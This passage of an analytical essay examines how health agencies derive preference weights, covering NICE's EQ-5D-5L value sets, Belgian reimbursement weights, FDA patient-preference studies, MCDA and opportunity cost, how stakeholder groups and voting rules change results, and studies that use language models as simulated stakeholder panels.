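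The reviewers criticised both the answers and the statistical model. Over half of the respondents said they found it hard to decide when two lives were equally good. For 47 per cent of respondents, more than a fifth of the valuations were inconsistent, for example because a state scored no higher than another that was clearly worse. Between 52 and 94 per cent gave at least one problematic answer, depending on how strictly the reviewers counted. The time trade-offs covered only 86 of the 3,125 states, and the values for the rest came from a model whose estimates had not stabilised.

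The original researchers replied point by point in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, 2020). They argued that a few well-chosen states are enough to estimate the effect of each problem, so the share of states covered matters little. They also defended many of the supposedly bad answers. The interview could not record a value below −1, so someone who thought two states were both at least that bad had to value them equally, even if one was worse. In the older 3L interviews, 75.2 per cent of respondents had made at least one inconsistent judgement, compared with 56.7 per cent in the newer study, although the earlier respondents also had two more states to value.

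The reply is convincing on coverage, since every value set of this kind extrapolates from a small sample of states. It is weaker on the mildest states, which Hernandez Alava and colleagues thought the model would overvalue. Van Hout and colleagues compared predicted and observed values for five of these states and found no support for that criticism. But while all five predictions are close to respondents' median, they are 0.05 to 0.08 above the mean. Van Hout and colleagues argue that errors near full health pull the mean down, because nobody can answer above 1 and so errors can only go downwards. If the low answers are real preferences instead of errors, the model does overvalue mild illness.

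Fiebig (2019), in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, expected that the two sides would have to compromise, and noted that some of the criticisms were not specific to the English study. NICE decided against the new values, citing the independent check and reports from four experts. It told companies to keep using the 3L values and to convert any 5L answers to fit them. NICE applied a strict standard to changing its weights, but the old weights had not passed an equivalent check, so its refusal is not evidence that they were more accurate.

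### The values NICE adopted in 2026

NICE also asked for a new study with tighter quality control. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, mostly by video call. The researchers excluded any valuation that a participant wanted to reconsider. Independent reviewers assessed the data at five points during the study, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary by ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. The new values give more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the 3L values did.

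The worst possible state has almost the same value as before, −0.567 instead of −0.594. The new values for states between that and full health are mostly higher and closer together. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, calculated how the new values would have affected 39 past NICE decisions. They took the economic models from those appraisals, converted the 3L values to 5L and left everything else unchanged.

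| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The signs are opposite because of how QALY gains are calculated. Suppose the new values raise a poor state of health from 0.50 to 0.60 and a good one from 0.80 to 0.83. An extra year of life in the poor state is then worth 0.60 QALYs instead of 0.50. But moving a patient from the poor state to the good one for a year gains only 0.23 QALYs, down from 0.30. With the median changes in the table, a cancer drug at £35,000 per QALY would fall to £30,800, and a migraine treatment at £20,000 would rise to about £31,800.

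*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values. The association analysed 71 appraisals and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. It represents the companies that sell them, but its results point in the same direction as those of Biz and colleagues. NICE expects little effect on its recommendations. It points out that the sample of medicines that don't extend life is small, and that their QALY gains are often so slight that a modest price cut would bring the cost per QALY down again. This forecast rests partly on confidential price data, so outsiders cannot check it.

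NICE's equality assessment found that the change could disadvantage people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, among others. NICE promised to brief its committees on the problem and remind them where they have discretion, but it did not change the values.

The authority of these values also depends on which question the interviewers asked. In a time trade-off, people think about their own lives. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, notes that people often answer differently when asked how the health service should set priorities. For patients near the end of life, many would then put better quality of life ahead of longer life, whereas the new values tend to favour life-extending medicines. NICE has a separate severity weight, which multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for conditions that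 take away a large amount of patients' future health. NICE justified that weight by society's preferences too, but OHE's research suggests that the present version does not match them well.

### Belgium's weights for reimbursement

QALYs leave out much that a funder may care about, such as how many people have a disease. The Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre, a public research agency, wanted weights for a wider set of criteria. It invited 20,000 people from the national register and 421 members of public decision-making and advisory bodies to take part in a DCE. *What Does the Public Want?* (Cleemput, Devriese and colleagues, 2018) compares the answers of 4,288 citizens with those of 161 policy makers.

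The survey consisted of three small DCEs, because the agency splits a funding decision into separate questions. To judge therapeutic need, respondents chose which of two patient groups most needed a better treatment. To judge societal need, they chose between two diseases that differed in how common they were and how much public money each patient cost. To judge added value, they chose which of two new treatments the health insurance should pay for. Each person made three choices about therapeutic need, one about societal need and four about added value, and the researchers spread the combinations over 24 versions of the questionnaire. They excluded 197 citizens who chose a treatment that was worse in every respect.

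Cleemput and colleagues calculated the weights in an unusual way. They removed one criterion at a time from the statistical model and measured how much worse it then explained people's choices. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of the full model, a measure of how well it fits, and ℓ₋ᵢ is the log-likelihood without criterion i, the weight is

wᵢ = (ℓ − ℓ₋ᵢ) / Σⱼ(ℓ − ℓ₋ⱼ)

The last column of the table shows what the public's weights would be if calculated in the more common way, from the spread of the coefficients.

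| Criterion | Policy makers | Public | Public, by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapeutic need** | | | |
| Quality of life | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Inconvenience of current treatment | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Life expectancy | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| **Societal need** | | | |
| Public spending per patient | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Number of people with the disease | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| **Added value** | | | |
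| Change in quality of life | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Change in number of people with the disease | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Change in life expectancy | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Change in public spending | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Change in inconvenience | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For societal need, the public's ranking of spending and the number of patients depends on the formula. The published weights put spending (0.65) well ahead of the number of patients (0.35), which suggests that citizens and policy makers disagree. When weights are measured by spread, the number of patients comes first for both groups. The likely reason is that spending had only two levels, so any two diseases that differed on it differed by the full range, while many pairs were only one or two steps apart on the four-level scale for the number of patients. Spending therefore explained more of the choices in this survey. A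 committee that used the published figures as ordinary swing weights would give spending more influence than the same citizens' choices imply.

The table omits age, the criterion with the largest effect on therapeutic need. The descriptions of patient groups included age, and people strongly preferred to help those under 65 over those above 80. The spread of the age coefficients was 1.98, larger than the spreads of the other three criteria combined. But the researchers gave age no weight because they had included it only to help respondents judge what losing five years of life meant, and did not regard it as a direct criterion for reimbursement. There are good reasons to keep a public preference against the very old out of a funding formula, but leaving it out means that the public's choices set the weights only among criteria the experts had already accepted.

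Many of the levels were also vague. A new treatment "increases the life expectancy of patients" by an unspecified amount, so nobody can say how many years the weight of 0.14 refers to. Cleemput and colleagues leave the appraisal committee to score the size of an effect, and say that it still needs rules for doing so. Respondents also seem to have paid little attention to amounts. Citizens judged therapeutic need equally great whether patients died five years early or almost immediately.

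A Belgian commission tested the weights in a pilot on unmet therapeutic and societal needs, liked the method and decided to use it in practice. This gave the weights a real but limited role. They help a committee compare how much different diseases need better treatments, but the decision to pay for a particular treatment also depends on its added value, cost and evidence. Cleemput and colleagues want committees to deliberate after seeing the scores, partly because the weighted sum assumes preference independence and partly because it leaves out matters such as a disease's effect on the patient's family. They ask committees that depart from the ranking to explain why, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the public's preferences had mattered.

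### Patient preferences before a regulator

Regulators have used patients' weights mostly in close cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored a DCE on weight-loss devices, which Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) describe in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*. They surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about trade-offs between weight loss, side effects, the risk of death and other features. They used the results to build a tool that calculates how much weight loss a patient would require before accepting a device with given risks. A risk-tolerant patient would need to lose about 10 per cent of body weight, and keep it off for five years, to accept a 0.01 per cent risk of death.

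The FDA used this evidence in January 2015, when it approved the Maestro, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the stomach and the brain. In the main trial, patients with an active implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the target of 10. The FDA approved the device anyway, and mentioned the survey as evidence that some patients would accept its risks for that much weight loss. The survey helped the agency decide whether the benefit was still worthwhile, but it probably didn't settle the matter alone, because the FDA also cited longer-term trial data and its outside advisers' view that the benefits outweighed the risks. In 2016 the agency issued guidance for device companies that choose to submit such studies.

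Medicines regulators are now writing common guidance on patient preference studies through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. On 19 November 2025, ICH members endorsed a draft for public consultation, which the FDA has published as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. Under the draft, companies should consider a preference study early in a drug's development, involve patients in its design, and specify the analysis in advance. They should first check whether existing research answers the question, and justify using a study from another region. The draft recommends no particular method and warns against substituting the preferences of doctors or carers for those of patients.

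The draft describes several uses for weights. Trials often combine events such as death, stroke and a hospital stay into one outcome that counts them equally. A preference study could supply weights that reflect how bad patients think each event is. Patients could also state the highest risk they would accept for a given benefit, or researchers could identify a group that accepts more risk than others. But the drafters state that preference information "does not replace" efficacy and safety studies, and that regulators may consider it alongside them. Patients can say they would accept a 1 per cent risk of stroke for a certain benefit, but only clinical evidence can show whether a drug provides that benefit and whether the risk is 1 per cent or 5. Even when final, the guidance will not bind the FDA.

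### Agencies that tried weighted scores

Unlike a preference study, a full MCDA gives each option a total score. Few agencies have based funding decisions on that score. Cleemput and colleagues mention that the agency in Lombardy, Italy, used MCDA for reimbursement decisions and that Colombia was piloting it. Thailand used its ratings only to select interventions for further assessment. After its AHP workshops, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care did not make weighted totals a routine part of its assessments.

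The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American body that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, tried MCDA with its voting panels and dropped it because it found the technique too complicated to use reliably. Better software or training might overcome this practical objection. The panels still consider benefits that the QALY leaves out, but they discuss and vote on them instead of calculating a total. Other critics object that a total gives committees a mechanical answer when they need to argue about a case. Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues (2019), who reviewed 36 MCDA studies in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies*, partly accept this criticism. They advise agencies always to include deliberation, and they regard numerical weights as an optional addition to a table of how each option performs.

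### What the money would have done elsewhere

The most damaging objection to MCDA concerns opportunity cost, the benefit that other patients lose when a health service spends its money on something new. Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018) raise it in *Does MCDA Trump CEA?* (CEA is cost-effectiveness analysis). Suppose a health service has £10 million to spend. One treatment improves on current care by 80 points in total and uses the whole budget, while two others cost £5 million each and improve on current care by 60 points each. A committee that funds the treatment with the highest score gains 80 points, when the other two together would have gained 120.

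Including cost as a criterion does not solve the problem. In Belgium, the weight of 0.07 for public spending reflects how citizens reacted to being told that a treatment raised or reduced spending per patient. They had no information about which services would shrink to pay for it, so their answers can't measure what other patients would lose. With so small a weight on spending, a high score on quality of life could compensate for almost any price.

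Cost-effectiveness analysis handles this with the threshold. If the health service gains one QALY for every £k it spends on other care, the net effect of a new treatment is

net QALYs = ΔQ − ΔC/k

where ΔQ is the QALYs it gains and ΔC its extra cost. The drug that gained 1 QALY for £24,000 produces a net gain of 0.2 QALYs if k is £30,000. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in a report on how to estimate NICE's threshold, put k at only about £13,000 for the English health service. At that figure, the same £24,000 would have bought about 1.85 QALYs elsewhere, so paying for the drug causes a net loss of 0.85.

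Defenders of MCDA reply that a weighted score can include the same subtraction. An analyst can leave cost out of the score, then deduct the points the money would have produced in other services. In principle this answers the objection, and it could count losses that QALYs miss. But the analyst must estimate how many points existing services produce per pound, which is much harder than estimating QALYs per pound because each MCDA has its own criteria and scale. Dividing points by cost is easier, and would have led to the right pair of treatments in the £10 million example. However, it only ranks the options on the list, so it cannot show whether any of them is better than the care it would displace.

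Defenders can also point out that official thresholds do not necessarily measure opportunity cost. NICE's new range of £25,000 to £35,000 is about two to three times the estimate by Claxton and colleagues. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) explains that regulations laid in March 2026 gave ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold. If the threshold is too high, NICE can value health with carefully elicited public weights and still approve treatments that reduce the population's health overall. Even so, critics can use a stated threshold to calculate the loss, which they cannot do from an MCDA total that has no equivalent figure.

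The objection is weaker when a hospital chooses between two AI triage tools at the same price, because buying either one displaces the same amount of other care. The tools may still differ in how much care they displace once in use. If one raises 150 more false alarms per 1,000 patients, nurses spend time on those alarms that they could have spent with other patients. A panel that weights false alarms only by how annoying they are will give them too little weight.

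## Whose weights should count?

A hospital that wants weights for its triage software can ask patients, the public or its own staff, and each group's answers may lead it to choose a different tool. Health agencies differ on whom to ask. England uses the public's values for states of health, while the draft ICH guidance on preference studies calls for patients' answers.

### Three claims to be heard

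Patients have more at stake than anyone else in the hospital, since they may die if the software misses a heart attack. They also know about consequences that others overlook, such as what it is like to wait a week for a second scan after a false alarm. And because competent adults may refuse a treatment or accept its risks, it would be odd for other people alone to decide how much those risks matter.

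The main difficulty with patients' weights is adaptation. People with a long-term illness or disability commonly rate their lives higher than healthy people expect to rate the same life. This is partly because they have learned that the condition leaves more room for a good life than they once feared. They may also have lowered their expectations or begun to forget what good health was like. Patients' knowledge is a reason to prefer their weights, but a questionnaire can't easily separate it from lowered expectations, which give no such reason.

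Adaptation can also count against patients. The better they cope with an illness, the more highly they value life with it, which strengthens the case for treatments that extend that life but weakens the case for a cure. NICE's new, higher values have the same effect. A funder that switches to patients' values therefore helps some patients and harms others.

With clinical AI, adaptation probably matters most for things people live with for years, such as constant monitoring. Selection is a bigger worry for sudden events, because a patient panel leaves out people who died of a missed emergency and people whose illness was never found.

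The public has a different kind of claim, because its members pay for the health service through taxes or premiums and any of them may become a patient. Someone who doesn't know which patient she will be has reason to consider both the one whose emergency goes unflagged and the one who waits longer because nurses are answering false alarms. This impartiality matters a lot when one budget has to cover many diseases, since each patient group could otherwise give the highest weight to its own disease.

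But most members of the public have no experience of what they are judging. People asked to imagine going blind tend to picture the first weeks rather than the tenth year. Few have seen a clinical alert or know what staff do after one. They will answer anyway, and the analyst may end up with precise weights based on opinions that people formed during the survey. Better explanations help, but they give the researchers who write them more influence over the answers. The public is also not completely impartial. If software makes more errors on dark skin, a respondent with light skin knows that the extra errors will not affect her.

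Clinicians see hundreds of cases and know what usually follows a miss or a false alarm. They may also have to answer in court for a decision that the software influenced. A practical reason to count their weights is that staff who think a tool has the wrong priorities may ignore its alerts.

Most of this expertise concerns what the consequences are, while a weight measures how much they matter. A hospital can rely on its doctors to describe the consequences accurately and let other people weigh them. Staff also face burdens that patients don't share. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed tumour, but not over an unnecessary scan, has a reason to accept more false alarms than her patients would, while a nurse who has to answer every alarm has a reason to accept fewer. The hospital should count these burdens, but as separate criteria, so that they aren't mixed into the weight for harm to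 patients.

Whose weights should count depends on the decision. A patient choosing her own glucose monitor should use her own weights, and a national service dividing its budget has good reason to use the public's. Triage software falls in between, because one setting applies to everyone in the waiting room. Patients and the public have the better claim to weigh missed emergencies against longer waits, while staff know best how many alarms they can handle before they stop responding properly.

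### How far do the groups differ?

If all three groups gave similar weights, the choice between them would hardly matter. Garau, Hampson and colleagues (2017), in *Applying a Multicriteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Approach to Elicit Stakeholders’ Preferences*, compared nine patients, five clinicians and five payers (hospital, regional and national decision makers) in Italy. The participants weighted 13 criteria for judging new medicines, then scored the lymphoma drug obinutuzumab on each.

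Patients gave the most weight to the type of therapeutic benefit and the severity of the disease, at 11 per cent each. Clinicians gave the most weight to severity, at 15 per cent, followed by effectiveness, at 12 per cent. Payers gave the most weight to unmet need and the cost of treatment, at 11 per cent each, followed by the quality of evidence, at 10 per cent. Patients gave cost only 5 per cent and also rated the quality of evidence a low priority. Patients and clinicians broadly agreed, and payers differed from them mainly on cost and the quality of evidence.

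Some of these numbers partly reflect the design of the questionnaire. Participants first divided 100 points among five domains, then another 100 among the criteria in each domain. Someone who divided the points evenly at both stages would give each criterion 10 per cent in a domain with two criteria, but 6.7 per cent in a domain with three. The type of therapeutic benefit and the quality of evidence both belong to domains with two, so patients' 11 per cent and payers' 10 per cent are close to what an even split would produce. The gap between the groups on the cost of treatment is more reliable, because both weighted it within the same domain of three. Participants also had only definitions and scoring scales to guide their weights, and some of the scales gave no amounts. The worst score on cost, for example, stood for "substantial additional expenditures", and Garau and colleagues accept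 that two respondents could interpret this differently.

The patients also disagreed with each other. Their weights for disease severity had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the patients' average and the clinicians'. Three of the nine scored obinutuzumab as cheaper than the alternative when the evidence they were given showed the opposite, which suggests they misunderstood part of the task. The drug's manufacturer, Roche, funded the study, and participants came from existing manufacturer networks. The results show that such differences can arise, but not how large they are among Italian patients or payers in general.

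Sánchez-Martínez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues used a much larger sample in *Design of a Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Framework*, a Spanish study that sought weights for assessing expensive or widely used technologies in the region of Murcia. Interviewers visited a representative sample of 494 residents at home, and 35 health service managers and senior clinicians answered online. Both groups divided points, as in the Italian study. They agreed on the order of the top three domains and differed significantly on only one of the five, economic impact, to which the public gave 13.9 per cent and the professionals 18.5 per cent. With only 35 professionals, though, the study could easily have missed other moderate differences.

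In both countries, budget managers gave more weight to money. They may understand better than others that spending on one patient leaves less for another. They may also be defending their own departments' budgets, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the weights alone.

### One vote per person or one per group?

A hospital that consults several groups has to combine their answers. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues gave the mean weights of residents and professionals equal influence, because residents made up 93 per cent of respondents and would have dominated a pooled average. The last two columns of the table compare equal weighting with pooling.

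| Domain | Public | Professionals | One vote per respondent | One vote per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the intervention | 28.1 | 23.7 | 27.8 | 25.9 |
| Outcomes | 24.6 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Knowledge about the intervention | 19.0 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Economic impact | 13.9 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Feasibility | 14.5 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 14.8 |

Feasibility counts slightly more than economic impact if each respondent gets one vote, and less if each group gets one vote. Giving each group one vote also gives each professional as much influence as 14 residents. That may be right if the professionals know something about costs that residents don't, but it needs a justification of that kind. Counting respondents is no more neutral, because the sample sizes depend on the research budget. If the region had paid for twice as many home interviews, the professionals' share of the votes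 would have halved.

The rule can also determine which treatment ranks first. In *Decision‐Making on First‐Line Treatment Alternatives in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, Sportoletti, Bombaci and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Italy to weigh the differences between five treatments. They used MACBETH, a method in which people use words to compare improvements, from "very weakly" to "extremely" important, and software converts the answers into weights. Respondents saw the worst and best level of each criterion, so the weights have a clear meaning.

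For patients with one genetic form of the disease, two treatments scored highest. Patients take venetoclax plus ibrutinib for a fixed period and zanubrutinib for as long as it works. Clinicians gave 24 per cent of the weight to treatment duration, which favours the fixed course. Patients gave 22 per cent to quality of life, which only zanubrutinib had been shown in trials to improve. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published group scores.

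| | Venetoclax + ibrutinib | Zanubrutinib |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (9) | 72.0 | 60.7 |
| Patients (5) | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| Payers and methodologists (6) | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| One vote per group | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| One vote per respondent | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| One vote per respondent, if 5 clinicians and 9 patients had taken part | 65.2 | 66.2 |

Sportoletti and colleagues gave each group one vote, and the fixed course came out ahead by 0.7 points. Giving each respondent one vote widens its lead, but only because more clinicians than patients took part. If the numbers of clinicians and patients were swapped, zanubrutinib would win. It would also win under group voting if the patients' share of the vote rose from a third to 40 per cent and the other groups split the rest. The company that sells zanubrutinib sponsored the study, so readers have good reason to check how much the result depends on the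 voting rule.

For patients with the other genetic form, all three groups ranked zanubrutinib first, so no rule for combining their scores could have changed the winner. A hospital can first rank the options separately with each group's weights, and it has to decide whose weights count only if the rankings differ.

### What an average hides

An average can also misrepresent a single group if its members fall into distinct clusters. Suppose half the patients on a panel give a weight of 0.80 to missed emergencies, 0.10 to false alarms and 0.10 to reasons that a nurse can check. The other half, who have had long waits because of false alarms, give weights of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. With the ranges from the original triage example, the first half would accept 240 false alarms to avoid one missed emergency, and the second half would accept 10.

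The average weights are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, which imply a rate of 43 false alarms. No patient holds a view close to that. Averaging the two rates instead of the weights gives 125, so the "average patient" depends on which number the analyst averages.

Half the panel prefers tool A by 72 to 55, and the other half prefers tool B by 72 to 44. Averaging their weights hides this split and gives B a mild lead of 63.5 to 58.0. The hospital might still buy B, but it should know that half the patients would strongly object. It could also look for a compromise, such as a third tool that scores 70, 65 and 60 on the three criteria. This tool would get 68.5 with the first half's weights and 65 with the second half's. Neither half would rank it first, but both would score it within 7 points of their favourite.

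Analysts can use latent class models to group respondents who make similar choices and estimate weights for each group. This is especially useful when a product has adjustable settings. A glucose monitor can sound more alarms for users who want them, so its maker doesn't need to average users' preferences. A triage tool that sorts a single queue, however, has to use one setting for everybody.

### Who is missing when a hospital deploys AI?

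Patient preference studies usually describe something that a person can accept or decline. Much clinical AI instead runs in the background on everyone's records or scans. Suppose software searches 10,000 routine records for signs of a rare cancer that 20 of the patients have. It finds 16 of the 20 and flags 500 people who don't have the disease. If the hospital recruits its panel through a cancer charity, it will hear from people like the 20 with cancer. The 500 will have unnecessary scans and anxious weeks, but they did not ask for the search and belong to no patient group. The other 9,480 gave up some privacy, probably without knowing it.

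Even a good survey can easily miss small groups for whom the system performs worse. Suppose a tool misses emergencies twice as often among the 5 per cent of patients who speak little of the local language. A representative sample of 400 would include about 20 of them, and fewer if the questionnaire is only in the main language. If these 20 give reliability across groups a weight of 0.40 and everyone else gives it 0.05, the average is about 0.07. The hospital can recruit more of them to measure their weights better, but if every patient is to count equally, it must scale their answers down to 5 per cent of the total. If it gives them half the say instead, the average rises to about 0.23, and other small groups can ask for the same treatment. A better first step is to rank the tools using the small group's own weights and check whether its members would reject the tool the majority prefers.

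A tool can also affect people outside the hospital's population. A vendor may make one city hospital's preferred alarm setting the default and sell the software to rural hospitals with half the nurses. Software that answers emergency calls affects people it tells to stay at home, who therefore never appear in the hospital's records. Recruiters can find more of these people by asking, for each criterion, who suffers when the software does badly on it, instead of starting with a list of professions and patient groups.

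Whoever chooses the criteria limits what other people can weight. In Murcia, eleven officials and managers from the health service agreed on the list of criteria, and residents could only divide points among those. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation. If a similar committee left privacy off the list for a clinical AI, survey respondents could not give it any weight.

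### Language models in place of stakeholders

Finding all these people takes time and money, so some researchers have asked language models to answer in their place. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) weights ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training. ChatGPT 5 played four experts and made the pairwise comparisons for the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). The resulting weights were 0.317 for realism and 0.016 for cost.

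The simulated panel's weights decided the outcome when Kampourakis and colleagues scored two cyber ranges. PowerCyber, which has real industrial hardware, scored higher with those weights, but ENIGMA would have won by 2.9 to 2.4 with equal weights. The consistency ratio of 0.07 was acceptable, but the prompt had told the model to check that it was below 0.10. Kampourakis and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative until human experts confirm them.

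*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) makes a more ambitious case. Ross and Ross had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play ten stakeholders who weighted criteria and chose a path for Germany's energy transition. The "Industry" character wanted faster grid expansion, "Civil Society" cared more about public acceptance and land use, and the panel settled on a compromise. Ross and Ross note that human panels are small and expensive, can follow a dominant member and rarely document dissent. A simulated panel can repeat the exercise at little cost, and theirs produced more than 250,000 words of transcripts across the whole project. They call the result "a transparent audit trail of the value judgements" behind the choice.

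An audit trail is useful only if the judgements in it are stable. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such judgements are. Two versions of the Qwen3.5 model, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, played a patient, a physician and an operations manager. They chose between ways of running an emergency department, where shorter waits required a minor injuries unit to open for more hours a week. Each pair of options appeared in both orders.

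The smaller model mostly picked whichever option came first. Always predicting the first option was right for 85 to 90 per cent of its choices, and also using the waits and opening hours made the predictions no more accurate. In a separate test where one option was better on both counts, the smaller model still chose the worse one 6 times out of 30, always when the better one came second. The larger model never made that mistake. But when the options involved a trade-off, it chose the same option in both orders for only 35 per cent of pairs when answering as a patient, 29 per cent as a physician and 61 per cent as an operations manager. Some of this inconsistency is random variation, since the models also changed 10 to 25 per cent of their answers when they were given the same question again with the options in the same order.

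Weights from such choices are very uncertain. For the smaller model's patient and physician, the 95 per cent interval for the weight on waiting time covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. For the larger model's patient, it ran from 0.71 to 1.00, which was still wide enough to affect the decision. Using the average weight led to a plan with 74 opening hours a week. Guarding against the worst case in the interval led to 56 hours, which added about a minute to the average wait. The two methods produced different plans in five of the six combinations of model and role.

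Boresta and colleagues also had simulated staff discuss their weights. In an experiment on clinic appointments, a still smaller model played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler, who rated patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. Before the discussion, each character gave the criterion linked to its role more weight than the other characters did, in all 12 comparisons. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this clearly held in only 3 of the 12 and had reversed in 6. When the characters also exchanged arguments, it held in 1 and had reversed in 3. Simply averaging the scores kept the differences. Simulated stakeholders may therefore reach a compromise after drifting from the interests they were supposed to represent.

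These models were small, and they ran with reasoning mode off in the emergency department tests. The strongest models of late 2026 may be far more consistent. But a consistent model can still be wrong about how people would answer, and Boresta and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with human ones.

Such comparisons give mixed results. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that average ratings from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. Those ratings concerned a widespread preference for careful thought over gut feeling, which probably appears often in the models' training text, whereas the number of false alarms that nurses in a particular hospital would accept does not.

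In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, models played patients who consulted another model about their symptoms. In 26 of 30 cases, ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. They did better than real participants on average, and their results only weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* also warns that models' answers can vary less than answers from a human population. Neither work concerns value weights, but too little variation would be a serious fault in a simulated panel because it would hide the clusters and small groups that an average already conceals. According to Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, it is still unclear how closely simulated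 patients match real ones, and whether they do so equally well across demographic groups.

Even if a future model could predict any group's weights almost perfectly, a hospital would know this only after checking its answers against real people, and would have to check again as tools and attitudes changed. Any authority the numbers had would come from those people and not from the transcripts, which record what the model wrote about civil society, not what anyone in it believes.

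A defender could reply that surveys also let a few people speak for many, since the 1,200 adults behind the new UK health values represent millions who were never interviewed. But those adults live under the decisions their answers influence, and researchers can go back and ask them why they answered as they did. The defender could also point out that hospitals already let relatives speak for patients who can't answer, such as infants or people in a coma. But doctors can challenge a relative, who also has knowledge of the patient and duties towards her that a simulated relative lacks.

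Before surveying real stakeholders, a hospital can still use simulated ones to test its questionnaire, find criteria that the managers forgot, and see which trade-offs are likely to change the decision. If it can then afford only 20 real respondents, it should not add 10,000 simulated ones to enlarge the sample. The larger sample would give a very precise estimate of how the model tends to answer but no new information about the patients.

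## What do patients, clinicians and the public want from clinical AI?

Researchers have studied what people want from clinical AI mostly through discrete choice experiments (DCEs). A 2026 systematic review of English-language DCEs on AI in health care, covering work up to March of that year, found 27 studies with 28 experiments. Sample sizes ranged from 39 to more than 2,000 people. Sixteen studies surveyed the public, seven health professionals and five patients, with one study counted twice.

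Some studies covered several uses of AI, so the reviewers compared 30 combinations of disease and use. Effectiveness, which often meant diagnostic accuracy, was the most important criterion in 17 of them. Presentation format, such as whether a chatbot looks human, came last in nine, and privacy came last in eight. Researchers had nevertheless asked about presentation format almost as often as effectiveness (27 times versus 28).

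Priorities varied with what the AI was for. Performance-related criteria came first in six of the seven diagnostic uses and four of the eight screening uses, while usability-related criteria came first in four of the seven decision support uses. Clinicians also differed. The 91 American primary care providers and 66 radiologists whom Hendrix and colleagues surveyed about breast cancer put effectiveness first. But von Wedel and Hagist's 114 German radiologists cared most about how much time a tool would save, and 362 clinicians in Ghana, surveyed by Bankuoru Egala and colleagues, put effectiveness last of six criteria. These clinicians were judging different tools, so differences between the tools may explain the results as much as differences between the clinicians.

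The figure of 17 out of 30 makes effectiveness look slightly more dominant than it is. Four of the 17 come from one Australian study by Vo and colleagues, which used the same criteria in four scenarios. If each study counts once, effectiveness comes first in 13 of 27. The category is also broad. In a Chinese study by Zhang and colleagues, it covers how specific the AI's results are to the user's symptoms.

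### One safety criterion among 163

These studies provide almost no information on how much weight people give to safety. The reviewers sorted all 163 criteria that researchers had offered respondents into categories, and only one fell under safety, compared with 14 under privacy.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of information labels for a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The safety item on the label said whether audits for malfunctions were proactive or reactive. Proactive auditing raised the probability that patients would trust the app by 0.08 percentage points and that they would use it by 0.74 points, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Telling patients that a clinician checks the results raised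 these probabilities by 15.5 and 17.9 points, and regulatory approval raised them by 19.3 and 13.3 points.

The patients were comparing two ways of managing malfunctions, not two amounts of harm, so the numbers labelled "safety" don't show that patients are indifferent to harm. They may also have assumed that an approved app backed by a clinician was safe whatever the audit policy.

A hospital that wants a safety weight therefore has to derive it from related criteria, which overlap. People who want a clinician present or a regulator's approval probably want them partly because they expect fewer errors, so adding a new weight for harm to the published weights for accuracy, oversight and approval would risk double counting.

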